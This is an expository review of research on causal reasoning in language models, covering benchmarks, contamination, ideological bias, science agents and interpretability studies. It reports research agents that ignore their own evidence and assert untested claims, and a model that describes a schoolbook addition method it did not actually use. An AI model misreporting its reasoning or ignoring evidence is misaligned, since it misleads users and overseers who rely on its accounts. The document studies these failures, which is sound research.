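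Lee and colleagues found no reliable sign that a model was more accurate on the papers it could identify. However, they checked this only for the first task, and a model can memorize a result without being able to identify its source. They also tested the second task on 101 pairs whose target papers came out after August 2025. Average accuracy was 72.2%, compared with 74.75% on the original pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 90.6% to 82.2%, while some of the open models improved.

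The small average fall suggests that most of the accuracy does not depend on the model having seen the papers. But these scores combine pairs that agree with pairs that differ, and copying can produce a high score when most pairs agree. So the scores do not show whether Gemini 3.1 Pro would still get 80% of the differing pairs right if all the papers were new.

The answer key records the result that each paper's authors preferred, which may not be the true effect. Two studies can also disagree because they used different data or methods, as economists have often found with the minimum wage. A model that repeats the first study's result would then be marked wrong even if the effect was the same in both places. A better test would use studies that apply one method to several settings, such as those that compare minimum-wage increases in concentrated and competitive labour markets.

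### Effects that ideologies predict differently

If models rely on the usual direction of an effect, their errors may depend on which effects people usually write about. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, looked for this pattern in disputes over government intervention. For example, someone who favours free markets would expect a higher corporate tax rate to reduce business investment, while someone who favours intervention might not.

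They asked four language models what the pro-intervention and pro-market sides would each expect for every finding in *EconCausal*, without telling the models what the study had found. In 1,056 cases, most of the models gave the two sides different expectations. The published result matched one side's expectation in 878 of these, the pro-intervention side's in 507 and the pro-market side's in 371. Two economics professors reviewed a sample of the classifications and accepted more than 93% of them.

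The researchers then had 20 models predict the results. Disputed effects were harder to predict than others. Closed models averaged 60.8% on the 1,056 disputed cases and 74.5% on the rest of the benchmark. Seventeen of the 20 models were more accurate when the result fitted the pro-intervention expectation, and the table includes the three exceptions.

| Model | Result fits pro-intervention expectation | Result fits pro-market expectation |
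|---|---|---|
| Average of 13 closed models | 72.5% | 64.1% |
| Average of 7 open models | 66.1% | 51.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.6% | 69.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 71.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.6% | 83.0% |

The gap was 20.2 points for healthcare and 14.7 for welfare and redistribution, but only 1.0 for trade. It remained after several changes to the prompt.

The pro-market results may have been harder to predict for reasons unrelated to ideology. To test this, Lee and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate the difficulty of each case from 1 to 5. They then paired cases of equal difficulty from the same area of economics, which gave 352 on each side. The average gap shrank only from 10.5 to 9.5 points, and the same number of models showed a gap. But GPT-5 mini was one of the tested models and showed a gap itself, so its ratings could share the bias they were meant to rule out.

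A better rival explanation is that the models follow the base rate of the literature. The published result fitted the pro-intervention side in 57.7% of the 878 cases. Of the models' predictions that matched either side, 59.5% matched the pro-intervention side.

Following the base rate can produce a gap in accuracy without any political preference. Suppose a model has learned the answer in half the cases on each side, and in the rest chooses the pro-intervention result 57.7% of the time. It would be right in 78.9% of the cases that fit the pro-intervention expectation and 71.2% of those that fit the pro-market one. This 7.7-point gap is near the closed models' average of 8.5. Balancing the number of cases would not remove it, because the model would still favour the pro-intervention result when it had not learned the answer.

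The base rate probably explains a good part of the average gap but not the differences between models. Guessing in proportion to it can produce a gap of at most 15.4 points, and five of the models exceeded that. Claude Opus 4.6 leaned slightly the other way, though the base rate was the same. If journals are more likely to publish results that favour intervention, a model that follows the base rate would still inherit a bias.

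The researchers did not search a corpus or train models on different ones, so the study does not trace the gap to training text. They compared two Qwen models before and after instruction tuning, and the gap grew from 11.5 to 16.4 points in one and from 9.9 to 20.3 in the other. Because the base models already had a gap, post-training cannot be the only cause in these models. The gap in the base models could come from political commentary, the balance of published findings, or both.

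### Stories with unexpected causes

A model must use its own knowledge to answer an *EconCausal* question, because the description of the setting does not contain the result. Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024) removed this need in *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* by writing the causes into a story. They had a language model turn a chain of events, each causing the next, into a short story. They then asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a small Llama 3.1 model whether one event in the story caused another, and report mainly on GPT-4o.

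Some stories gave the events in causal order and others in reverse. One reversed story begins with a charity fundraiser, then describes the successful wine tasting that had made it possible, and then the art exhibition that had led to the wine tasting. GPT-4o did very well when causes came first, but much worse on the reversed stories, especially long ones. It often treated the first event mentioned as the cause. Llama 2 made a similar error after fine-tuning on sentences about numbered events, but GPT-4o had the story in its prompt, with the causes stated explicitly.

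The researchers also wrote stories that contradicted common knowledge. In one, a stressful job leads to lack of sleep, which makes a woman unusually cheerful. In that story the job is therefore a cause of her cheerfulness, but GPT-4o tended to answer questions about such stories from common knowledge.

To test this on real causal claims, the researchers built chains from CauseNet, the collection of claims from the web. A language model wrote the sentences in one set of stories, and those in another came from the original web pages. The researchers compared pairs of events that fitted GPT-4o's prior knowledge with pairs that conflicted with it. They asked the model for the answer directly or asked it to reason step by step first. In a third approach, the model extracted the whole causal chain from the story, and the researchers read the answer off that chain.

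| Story | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning | Extracted chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated text, no conflict | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Generated text, conflict | 67.2% | 73.1% | 98.7% |
| Web sentences, no conflict | 90.9% | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| Web sentences, conflict | 52.1% | 57.6% | 93.2% |

The extracted chains were almost always right, so GPT-4o could find the causal order in the story, but it did not use that order consistently when asked about two particular events. Extracting the chain also solved the problem with reversed stories. But the improvement disappeared when the researchers gave GPT-4o both its own chain and the reversed story and asked again. Yamin and colleagues suggest that rereading the story brings back the shortcut.

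The two methods test slightly different things, however. In a chain, each event counts as a cause of everything after it. A reader might not accept that, especially in stories made of sentences from different web pages. In one such story, fatigue causes accidents in mines and factories, and "these accidents" are the leading cause of injury for people aged 1 to 34. That range includes young children, who rarely work in such places, so a careful reader could deny that the story shows fatigue causing those injuries, while the extracted chain would still give the expected answer.

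The check with human readers does not resolve this, because nobody measured how people answered the questions about pairs of events. Researchers who had not seen the invented chains recovered the right order from 98 of 100 stories built on them, but GPT-4o also did well on that task. The effect of reversing the order is harder to explain away, because changing the order of the sentences does not change the chain or the expected answer.

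### Research agents that ignore their own results

The models in these tests received all their evidence at once. An AI agent, which is a language model connected to tools, can collect evidence and has more opportunities to revise its conclusions. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) tested agents in eight areas of chemistry, materials science and electronics. They ran agents based on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times in total.

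Some tasks had a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation or operating an atomic force microscope. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses. One was to identify the metals dissolved in a simulated liquid by adding chemicals, heating the sample or holding it in a flame. Another was to work out a hidden circuit by measuring the resistance between pairs of points. The agents did well on the simpler procedures. On the hardest versions of the chemical identification tasks, even the best combination of model and software scored below 60%.

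The researchers then examined how the agents had reached their answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step in a sample of traces, the written records of an agent's reasoning and actions. The labels marked hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, changes of belief and final commitments. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* gives the sample size as 619 traces.

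| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| The agent never updated a belief | 71% |
| It ignored evidence it had collected | 68% |
| It made a claim without testing it | 53% |
| It revised a belief because evidence refuted it | 26% |
| It used several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% |

For instance, an agent that suspects silver might add a chloride, see no white solid form, and report silver anyway. The figures do not show how often agents make errors this serious, because a trace counts towards the 68% if the agent ignored evidence even once, and some of the ignored results may not have mattered to the answer. The rate was also higher for tasks with a known procedure (82%), where agents performed best, than for tasks that required hypotheses (60%), so it is not a close guide to failure.

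The 26% figure is a share of all traces, including those in which the agent's first hypothesis was right and no evidence refuted it. The share of agents that revised their hypothesis after a result contradicted it would be more informative. The researchers did not record scientists working on the same problems, so it is unclear how much better people would have done by these measures.

The labels seem fairly reliable. On 25 traces, the model's labels matched human ones 95.7% of the time, while two people agreed 92.6% of the time. But a trace contains only what the agent wrote, and an agent may use a result without mentioning it.

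Ríos-García and colleagues attribute the patterns to the language models rather than the software that connects them to tools. Differences in the models' reasoning ability explained far more of the agents' success than the choice between two kinds of software. The researchers also started some agents with the first steps of an earlier successful run. This helped with known procedures, but the agents got better at identifying chemicals only when they received nearly the whole solution. The researchers conclude that developers will have to train models to reason scientifically, but the study covered only three models and did not test such training.

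*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) points in the same direction. It describes an agent that planned its own research and moved from hypotheses to tests to evidence and then to new hypotheses, without stating a belief and revising it. To address this, the paper proposes a protocol that makes the agent record each change of belief with the evidence for it. Such a record would make an agent's errors easier to find, but an agent could also settle on an answer for other reasons and fill in the record afterward.

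An agent can also get the right result for the wrong reason. *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* describes 28 attempts by coding agents to rediscover a known way of telling particles apart in a physics simulation. In 4 of 20 attempts with the main model and 4 of 8 with two other models, the result looked right, but the reasoning behind it was wrong and failed when the conditions changed. A test of the final answer alone would miss this error, though the number of attempts is small.

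### Newer agents and reversed data

The models that Ríos-García and colleagues studied are no longer the strongest. According to Science News, researchers still need to test agents built on reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in steps, although GPT-OSS-120B is already a reasoning model. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) tested much newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on different tasks. They changed the data behind 18 questions about gene activity in individual cells, so that they knew which answer each version of the data supported.

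The researchers removed the evidence for the right answer in one version and reversed that evidence in another, for example by moving a gene's activity to a different type of cell. They also asked the questions without any data.

| Model | Correct with original data | Correct without data | Followed reversed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% |
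| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% |

The agents could answer most of the questions from memory, so their high scores are weak evidence that they analysed the data. Zhang and Li therefore counted how often an agent gave the right answer at first, changed it or pointed out the problem when they removed the evidence, and followed the evidence when they reversed it. The three Claude models averaged 95% on accuracy but only 41% on this stricter measure. Haiku, the least accurate of the five models, scored highest on the stricter measure.

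Keeping an answer after the evidence for it has been removed can be reasonable. In one test, researchers deleted the gene PECAM1 from the data and asked which gene identifies the cells that line blood vessels. The agent found that PECAM1 was missing but chose it anyway as "the only option left". This was sensible because PECAM1 was correct and the question allowed only the listed answers. When the researchers added the option that the data were insufficient, agents gave the original answer less than half as often.

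The reversed data are a better test because they support a definite answer. A biologist might reasonably distrust data that contradict well-known biology, but would presumably mention the conflict. Most agents that kept the original answer never mentioned one. Agents followed reversals that looked biologically ordinary only slightly more often than reversals overall (67% compared with 61%).

Zhang and Li then replaced the gene names in ten of the questions with meaningless codes, both in the data and in the text. Without data, the Claude models' accuracy fell from 87% to 27%, which is close to guessing. With the original data, accuracy hardly changed, so the agents could do the analysis. When the data were reversed, the agents followed them 93% of the time, up from 58% with the real names. Ten questions is a small sample, and the codes also remove other clues that names provide. Still, the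 most likely explanation is that the agents could often read the data correctly when they saw the real names, but let what they remembered about a gene override it.

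## Tests that remove familiar wording

Other researchers replace names in causal questions, much as Zhang and Li did with gene names. They substitute neutral or invented names for those that could give away the answer, and keep the causal structure and the numbers the same.

### One calculation in three wordings

In a hypothetical town, half of the people are old and half are young. Age affects whether people smoke and whether they get lung cancer, smoking may also affect lung cancer, and no other factors are involved. Only 20% of the old people smoke, compared with 80% of the young. The table shows the share of each group that gets lung cancer.

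| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 40% | 30% |
| Young | 15% | 5% |
| Everyone | 20% | 25% |

Does smoking raise the chance of cancer in this town? Smokers get cancer less often overall, but only because most of them are young. Age is a confounder. To remove its influence, one has to work out what would happen if everyone smoked and if nobody did, with the same mix of ages each time:

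everyone smokes: 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 15% = 27.5%

nobody smokes: 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5%

Smoking therefore raises the chance of cancer by 10 percentage points. But a model can answer "yes" without doing the arithmetic, because its training text often states that smoking causes cancer.

In a second version, "murb" stands for being old, "dask" for smoking and "fenn" for getting cancer. Half of the people are murb, 20% of murb people dask, and so on. The calculation and the answer stay the same, but the model can't rely on remembered sentences about smoking and cancer.

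A third version uses plain English but contradicts common knowledge. It describes another imaginary town and replaces old age with spending the day outdoors, smoking with sunscreen, and cancer with sunburn. The numbers stay the same, so sunscreen raises the chance of sunburn by 10 percentage points in this town.

| How the model answers | Smoking | Invented names | Sunscreen |
|---|---|---|---|
| It recalls what people usually say | Right | Guesses | Wrong |
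| It compares the overall rates | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| It adjusts for the confounder | Right | Right | Right |

A model that answers the smoking question correctly but guesses on the dasking question may have recalled the first answer, or it may have failed on the second because of the strange words. If it also gets the sunscreen question wrong, recall is the better explanation, because that question contains no strange words. GPT-4o made errors like this when Yamin and colleagues gave it stories that contradicted common knowledge. A model that gets all three questions wrong has probably compared the overall rates, which is a mistake about causes rather than words. A real test also needs questions whose correct answer is "no", because otherwise a model could get full marks by always answering "yes".

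### CLadder, Corr2Cause and Caliper

In 2023, Zhijing Jin and co-authors built a benchmark of questions of this kind, called CLadder. A program chooses a causal diagram, a set of probabilities and a story, then writes a yes-or-no question and calculates the answer. The questions cover observation, intervention and counterfactuals, and some versions use nonsense words or contradict common sense. GPT-4 answered 62% correctly and Meta's first Llama model 44%, compared with 50% for guessing. Jin and co-authors found that nonsense words made almost no difference, but the scores were already so close to chance that they had little room to fall.

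Some of the same researchers also built Corr2Cause, a test without stories. It lists correlations between variables named by letters, and the model must work out which causal claims follow. For example, if A and B each correlate with C but not with each other, and no other variables are involved, then A and B must both be causes of C. Early models did little better than chance. Fine-tuning helped, but much of the improvement disappeared when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the sentences.

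In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) replaced the names in 1,500 CLadder questions with placeholders such as X₁ and X₂. They tested five small models (4 to 14 billion parameters) and nine larger ones (70 billion to about a trillion). Anyone can download most of these models, and none are from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. They also used CRASS and e-CARE, two multiple-choice tests about everyday causes and what-ifs.

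| Questions | Models | Original names | Placeholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder, observation | Small | 50.8% | 51.2% |
| CLadder, intervention | Small | 61.8% | 54.2% |
| CLadder, counterfactual | Small | 56.0% | 53.4% |
| CLadder, intervention | Larger | 64.2% | 57.5% |
| CRASS | Larger | 91.6% | 62.0% |
| e-CARE | Larger | 81.1% | 63.0% |

Some results are consistent with the models recalling familiar claims. In the small models, accuracy fell most on questions about whether one thing raises the chance of another, from 72.0% to 61.3%. It fell by 21.3 points in stories about vaccines and 12.1 points in stories about smoking, but rose by 8.8 points in stories about water.

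However, the models had to answer without working anything out first. Few people could adjust for a confounder that way, so the results mostly show what the models guess. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, lost only 3.2 points on CLadder, though about a fifth of its outputs contained no usable answer.

The large drops on CRASS and e-CARE are the weakest evidence. CLadder questions supply the information needed to calculate an answer, but CRASS and e-CARE questions rely on the reader's everyday knowledge. Yu and Zhou replaced every noun in these questions, so one about a boy who throws a stone at a window would become one about an X₁ who throws an X₂ at an X₃. Nobody could tell whether the X₃ would break, however well they understand causes.

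Some of the CLadder substitutions also damaged the questions. In one example, the percentages are for people who "drink coffee", but the question is whether "X₂ coffee" makes an alarm more likely to ring, because the program replaced "drinking" but not "drink". In another, freckles are X₃ in the data but X₂ in the question, where X₂ already stands for the treatment. Yu and Zhou acknowledge that some phrases became mildly ungrammatical, but the freckles error also changes what the question is about. They chose their three printed examples because the model's confidence fell furthest on them, so these faults may be less common in the rest.

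### Controls for a drop in accuracy

When accuracy falls after a test removes familiar wording, the model may have had no causal knowledge beyond the familiar claim. But the odd wording may also have led a capable model to answer wrongly, or the new questions may be faulty.

To check whether odd wording is causing trouble, researchers can ask a question about the same invented names that needs no causal reasoning, such as what share of the murb people dask. A model that fails this too has a reading problem. As a different control, Yu and Zhou put placeholders into CLadder questions that already had nonsense names, and the small models' average accuracy on intervention questions hardly changed. This doesn't show that placeholders are harmless, because the models were already close to chance, and one answered "no" to every intervention question.

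After seeing five worked examples, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, the largest of the small models, answered 72.2% of the placeholder questions about interventions correctly, up from 55.4%. Either it could do more than its first score suggested, or the examples taught it a shortcut.

Researchers can find faulty questions by having a program recalculate the answers from the finished text, asking people to solve a sample, and reading the questions on which scores fell most. They can also train a simple classifier that has no causal diagram. If it does well, the answers must be predictable from features of the text unrelated to causal reasoning.

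The best test of causal knowledge is to change the diagram and leave the names and numbers alone. Suppose the new diagram reverses one arrow, so that dasking affects whether people are murb instead of the other way round. Any resulting change in who is murb is then part of the effect of dasking, so the overall rates give the right answer. They show that dasking lowers the chance of fenn from 25% to 20%, so the correct answer changes from "yes" to "no". A model that changes its answer accordingly must have used the diagram, because nothing else in the question has changed.

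### Reasoning models and faults in CLadder

The strongest reasoning models with published results on these questions show no drop in accuracy when familiar wording is removed. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning. It scored 94.2% on CLadder's "easy" set, 94.1% with nonsense words and 95.2% on stories that contradict common sense. On 9,866 newly generated questions, it scored 94.7% with reasoning and 81.4% without. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93.5% with reasoning and 84.4% without. The results of small open models therefore do not apply to these systems. The study included no models from Anthropic or Google.

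A model that adjusts for confounders would score this way, but Clarke and colleagues found that CLadder questions can often be answered by easier methods. Many questions about the average effect of a treatment can be answered by comparing the first two percentages in the text. In the smoking town, comparing the overall rates gives the wrong answer, but the shortcut works so well on CLadder that such cases must be rare there. The correct answer to questions on "collider bias" is always that one thing does not affect the other, whatever the numbers are. Other questions can often be answered just by knowing which story the program used.

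Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, on features such as the question's length, its first two probabilities and whether it contained words like "increase". The classifier scored 87%, even though it cannot represent a causal diagram.

| Type of question | Random forest | GPT-5.5, reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
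| Average effect of a treatment | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| Effect on those who received the treatment | 99% | 89% | 88% |
| Collider bias | 100% | 95% | 70% |
| Adjusting for a confounder (74 questions) | 62% | 92% | 92% |
| Counterfactuals with fixed rules | 49% | 94% | 93% |

Clarke and colleagues conclude that the language models have most likely learned CLadder's patterns from copies of its data in their training text. This is possible because CLadder has been public since 2023, and another team saw OpenAI's o4-mini produce CLadder-style output without being asked to. Four open models that initially scored 52–64% all scored above 80% after training on 2,000 CLadder questions and above 94% after 16,000.

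But the results by type of question do not fit this explanation well. Compared with the random forest, the reasoning models did best on counterfactuals with fixed rules, where the random forest's shortcuts were useless. GPT-5.6 Sol did worst on collider bias, where the pattern is simplest and the random forest made no mistakes. A model that had learned how the program sets its answers should do best on those questions. Reasoning also raised the scores of models whose training data had not changed, so at least part of their accuracy probably comes from calculation. The models may still use subtler patterns that the random forest missed.

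Clarke and colleagues also tested five leading models without the background and the causal diagram, and their scores fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. The researchers see this as evidence that the models don't reason causally, but a statistician who read about smoking, cancer and age would adjust for age without being told to. When the researchers removed some or all of the probabilities, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Common knowledge could explain much of this, since a model needs no percentages to guess that smoking raises the chance of cancer. Reversing an arrow in the diagram would be a fairer test than deleting the diagram, because the model could not rely on the usual causal relationships.

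Changes in wording that don't affect the calculation can greatly change how often a model answers correctly. Clarke and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 the same question 100 times, and it was right every time. When they deleted "hard" from "hard-working", it was wrong almost every time. It was right only 8% of the time on a nearly identical question with different names.

The models also did badly on *CounterBench* (2025), a set of 1,200 counterfactual questions with formal rules and abstract names. Every GPT model that Clarke and colleagues tested scored between 48% and 53%, including GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning, while the random forest scored 79%. They conclude that high scores on CLadder do not generalise. But it would be strange for a model that answers 93% of CLadder's fixed-rule counterfactuals correctly to do no better than chance on similar questions. The prompt asked for a one-word answer,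 which may have hurt some models, and the answer key may contain errors. The key is unlikely to be random, though, because *CounterBench* reports that guiding models through the steps, with backtracking, improved their scores significantly. A program that solves each question from its stated rules could show whether the key is correct.

### Familiar events and unfamiliar causes

Researchers can also keep ordinary words but design the test so that familiar wording leads to the wrong answer. In *CausalFlip*, Wang, Zhu and Li (2026) wrote pairs of questions about the same three events with opposite answers. For example, the answer to "Do umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon?" is no, but the answer to "Does the monsoon cause both umbrella sales and traffic jams?" is yes. They put one question from each pair in the training data and the other in the test, so a model that copies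 the answer to the most similar training question will be wrong.

They added sets of events with a different structure so that models would not learn that one form of question always has the same answer. In one set, typing practice really does increase typing speed, while "city budget week" affects neither practice nor speed. They then trained the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 in several ways.

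| Training | Common cause | Chain | Common effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9% | 61.2% | 62.9% |
| Answers only | 52.4% | 63.9% | 65.5% |
| Reasoning steps and answers | 89.2% | 69.0% | 85.6% |
| Reasoning steps that gradually stop counting in training | 90.0% | 75.7% | 84.9% |

The low scores after answer-only training show only that the model learned little from answers alone. Wang and colleagues attribute them to matching by similarity, but if the model had mainly copied its answers from similar questions, it should have scored well below 50%.

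The reasoning steps helped a great deal, but the model may have learned something simpler than causal structure. In every set of the second kind, one event is unrelated to the other two. A model that can identify that event and recognise the form of the question can answer correctly without knowing which event causes which. Irrelevant text before the reasoning steps also lowered accuracy, by an average of 16.1 points with ordinary reasoning steps and 9.2 with those that gradually stopped counting. Wang and colleagues tested only one other model, also with 3 billion parameters, and did not train it on reasoning steps, so these results provide little evidence about larger systems.

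In *METER*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models on causes that are hard to know in advance. They took pairs of events from existing collections of text and showed them to three language models without the passage, keeping only the pairs that all three agreed had no inherent causal link. Each of the 4,145 remaining passages has one question at each causal level, and each question has five possible answers. For a passage about a patient with a blocked artery, the questions ask what caused the lack of blood to the heart, what would happen if doctors reopened the artery, and whether the damage would have been smaller if doctors had found the blockage earlier.

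| Model | Finding a cause | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5% | 81.9% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 82.2% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Next (Thinking) | 90.4% | 77.5% | 70.6% |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 78.0% | 67.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.2% | 78.2% | 62.1% |

The first column shows that models can find a cause in a passage even when they are unlikely to have known it beforehand. The decline across the other columns is harder to interpret. A passage usually states what caused an event and seldom what would have happened otherwise, so the later questions also need more inference from the text. Differences between passages cannot explain the decline, because each passage has all three questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the answers to the later questions, and people edited and checked them with an agreement score of 0.71–0.75 out of 1, so some of the answers may be debatable.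 Li and colleagues report that models were less faithful to the passage at the higher levels.

### Two causes of one effect

A language model's low score is more informative when people have tried the same problems. Psychologists have long studied how people reason about two independent causes of one effect. For example, a steep rent increase and the owner's illness might each close a café. Say half of all cafés have had the rent increase, half have an ill owner, and neither makes the other more likely. Each cause closes a café 80% of the time, and nothing else closes cafés.

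If a café has closed and its owner is healthy, the rent must be the reason. If the owner is ill, the chance that the rent also went up is

0.96 ÷ (0.96 + 0.80) ≈ 55%

where 0.96 is the chance of closing with both causes present and 0.80 the chance with illness alone. The illness already accounts for the closure, so there is less reason to suspect the rent. This is called explaining away. For cafés that nobody has checked on, the owner's health should make no difference to the chance of a rent increase, which stays at 50%.

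When two independent causes share an effect, people often seem to misjudge how likely one cause is given the other, whether or not they know the effect occurred. In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, Dettki, Lake and colleagues compared the answers of 48 students from a 2017 experiment with those of four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the same problems. In one problem, high urbanisation and low interest in religion each cause high social mobility. The students thought one cause more likely when the other was present, even when they knew nothing about the effect. GPT-3.5 made this mistake more strongly than the students did, but GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro treated the causes as independent. None of the models fully showed explaining away, in which confirming one cause of a known effect makes the other less likely.

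Newer models did better. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Are LLMs Biased Like Humans?*, gave the problems to more than 20 models. Most treated the causes as independent and explained away more strongly than the students, whose estimates for one cause differed by only about 10 points depending on whether the other was present. Models trained on human writing evidently do not pick up every human bias.

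The students' weak explaining away need not be an error, because the problems did not state how strong the causes were or whether anything else could produce the effect. Suppose each cause closes only 40% of the cafés that would otherwise stay open, and other troubles close 30% of cafés anyway. The chance that a closed café had a rent increase is then 66% when the owner is healthy and 56% when the owner is ill. This difference of about 10 points is like the students'. The 2026 study found that people allowed more for unmentioned causes, while most models treated the stated causes as nearly the only ones. The models' assumption helps in a textbook problem but could mislead in a real town where cafés close for many reasons. Treating the two causes as related is harder to defend, because the students had learned that the causes were independent.

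Knowledge of the subject seems to have had little influence on the answers. Neither study found that models relied on it more than people did, and the models' answers in 2026 did not differ significantly between sociology, economics and weather. But the original experiments used topics that students knew little about, and varied whether high or low urbanisation was the cause, so remembered facts were unlikely to affect the answers. Without these precautions, a model that associates city life with weaker religion might treat the two causes as linked.

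Dettki, Wu and Rehder also replaced the names with random strings such as "u8jzPde0Ig" and added irrelevant sentences. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned almost identically in every version. Many other models, especially smaller or older ones, changed their answers, but often changed them less when they reasoned step by step. The students never saw the random strings or irrelevant sentences, so the study doesn't show how much these would have confused people.

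## Studies of the model's internal workings

A model that adjusts for a confounder can give the same answer as one that uses a shortcut that happens to work. Researchers with access to a model's internal numbers can examine how it reached its answer.

### Reading and changing a model's activity

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small separate program that researchers train to read some fact from these numbers. If a probe can detect from a model's activations whether a passage describes a town with one employer or with many, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it when it predicts the effect of a minimum wage.

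Researchers test whether the model uses the information by changing the activations and observing the output. In an ablation, they remove part of the activations, for example by setting them to zero. In steering, they shift the activations in a chosen direction, such as from "one employer" towards "many employers". If the model then predicts that a minimum wage of $18 will reduce employment instead of raising it, it was using the information. In terms of Pearl's levels, a probe only observes the model, while ablation and steering are interventions.

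Probing and ablation both need a baseline. A flexible probe can compute facts that the model itself never computed, so researchers also train probes on networks with random parameters. Removing almost anything can make a model worse, so they compare each ablation with the removal of the same number of randomly chosen components.

### The Othello board inside the network

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network on 20 million random but legal games of Othello, each given only as a list of the squares played. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal just 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because a new network trained without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time on games it had never seen.

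They then trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which only add up weighted activations, were wrong on more than 20% of squares. A more flexible probe was wrong on only 1.7%, compared with about 26% when the network was untrained.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, discovered why the linear probes had failed. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it is black or white. Write +1 for black and −1 for white, +1 for the mover's discs and −1 for the opponent's, and +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. Then

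colour = owner × turn

A linear probe cannot do the multiplication needed to get colour from ownership. Linear probes for colour were right on at most 75% of squares, while linear probes for ownership reached 99.6%. When a probe fails, the model may still represent the information, but under a different description from the one the probe was trained on.

To test whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues changed the activations so that the probe read one disc as having the other colour. They compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move predicted and each legal move missed as an error. The network averaged 2.68 errors without the change and 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game can produce, errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network cannot have memorised the moves for such boards, so this is good evidence that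 it calculates moves from its internal board. Nanda and colleagues got a similar result just by adding a list of numbers to the activations in each layer.

### Why a network can have a board and not rely on it

Researchers disagree about what these results mean. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats them as a compelling example of a model keeping track of a changing world. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) also finds support for an internal board, using several larger models such as Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. But Vafa and colleagues tested Othello networks with the inductive bias probe, which examines what kind of rule a network adopts on new tasks. They found that the networks often treated different boards alike, and concluded that the networks don't rely on the board when they learn something new.

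Both findings can be true. Experiments that change the internal board show that it affects the network's choice of legal moves, which is the task the network was trained on. When the network learns a new task from a few examples, it can draw on anything in its activations, including the order of the moves, the empty squares and the legal next moves. Vafa and colleagues point out that an ordinary probe cannot show which of these the network uses. Suppose two boards differ in the colour of one disc but allow the same moves. A probe could tell them apart, but most of the network's activations would probably be the same for both, so a network trained on the new task with few examples could easily give them the same label.

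The network also has ways of finding legal moves besides using its internal board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often had the right moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. As the game board fills up, each empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so a simpler rule may be enough. Changing the internal board late in the game still changed the network's moves, with an average of only 0.11 errors, so the network seems to use several methods at once. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by jylin04 and co-authors that found a collection of rules of thumb inside an Othello network.

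*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that the state of an Othello board can be read from the activations of a network with a single layer, so representing the board doesn't require a long calculation. Similarly, a language model could represent how many employers a town has and use this to predict the next sentence of an economics article, but not use it when asked about an unfamiliar policy.

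### Addition and the carried one

Language models can also describe their own calculations, and researchers can compare these descriptions with the models' internal activity. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built an approximate copy of the model in which 30 million "features", many with a recognisable meaning, replace the neurons. They traced which features activate which others, then checked the resulting diagrams by changing features in the original model.

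Asked for 36 + 59, the model worked along two routes at once.

- **Rough size:** features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activated a feature for a sum near 92.
- **Last digit:** features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated a feature for a sum ending in 5.

The model answered 95, which is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. But they found that the model had used the same two routes to reach 95 in this conversation as before.

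According to Lindsey and colleagues, the model learned to add through training that adjusted its parameters until its sums were correct, but it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people have written. Its account of carrying the 1 is therefore inherited, and correctly describes how people add on paper but not what the model did.

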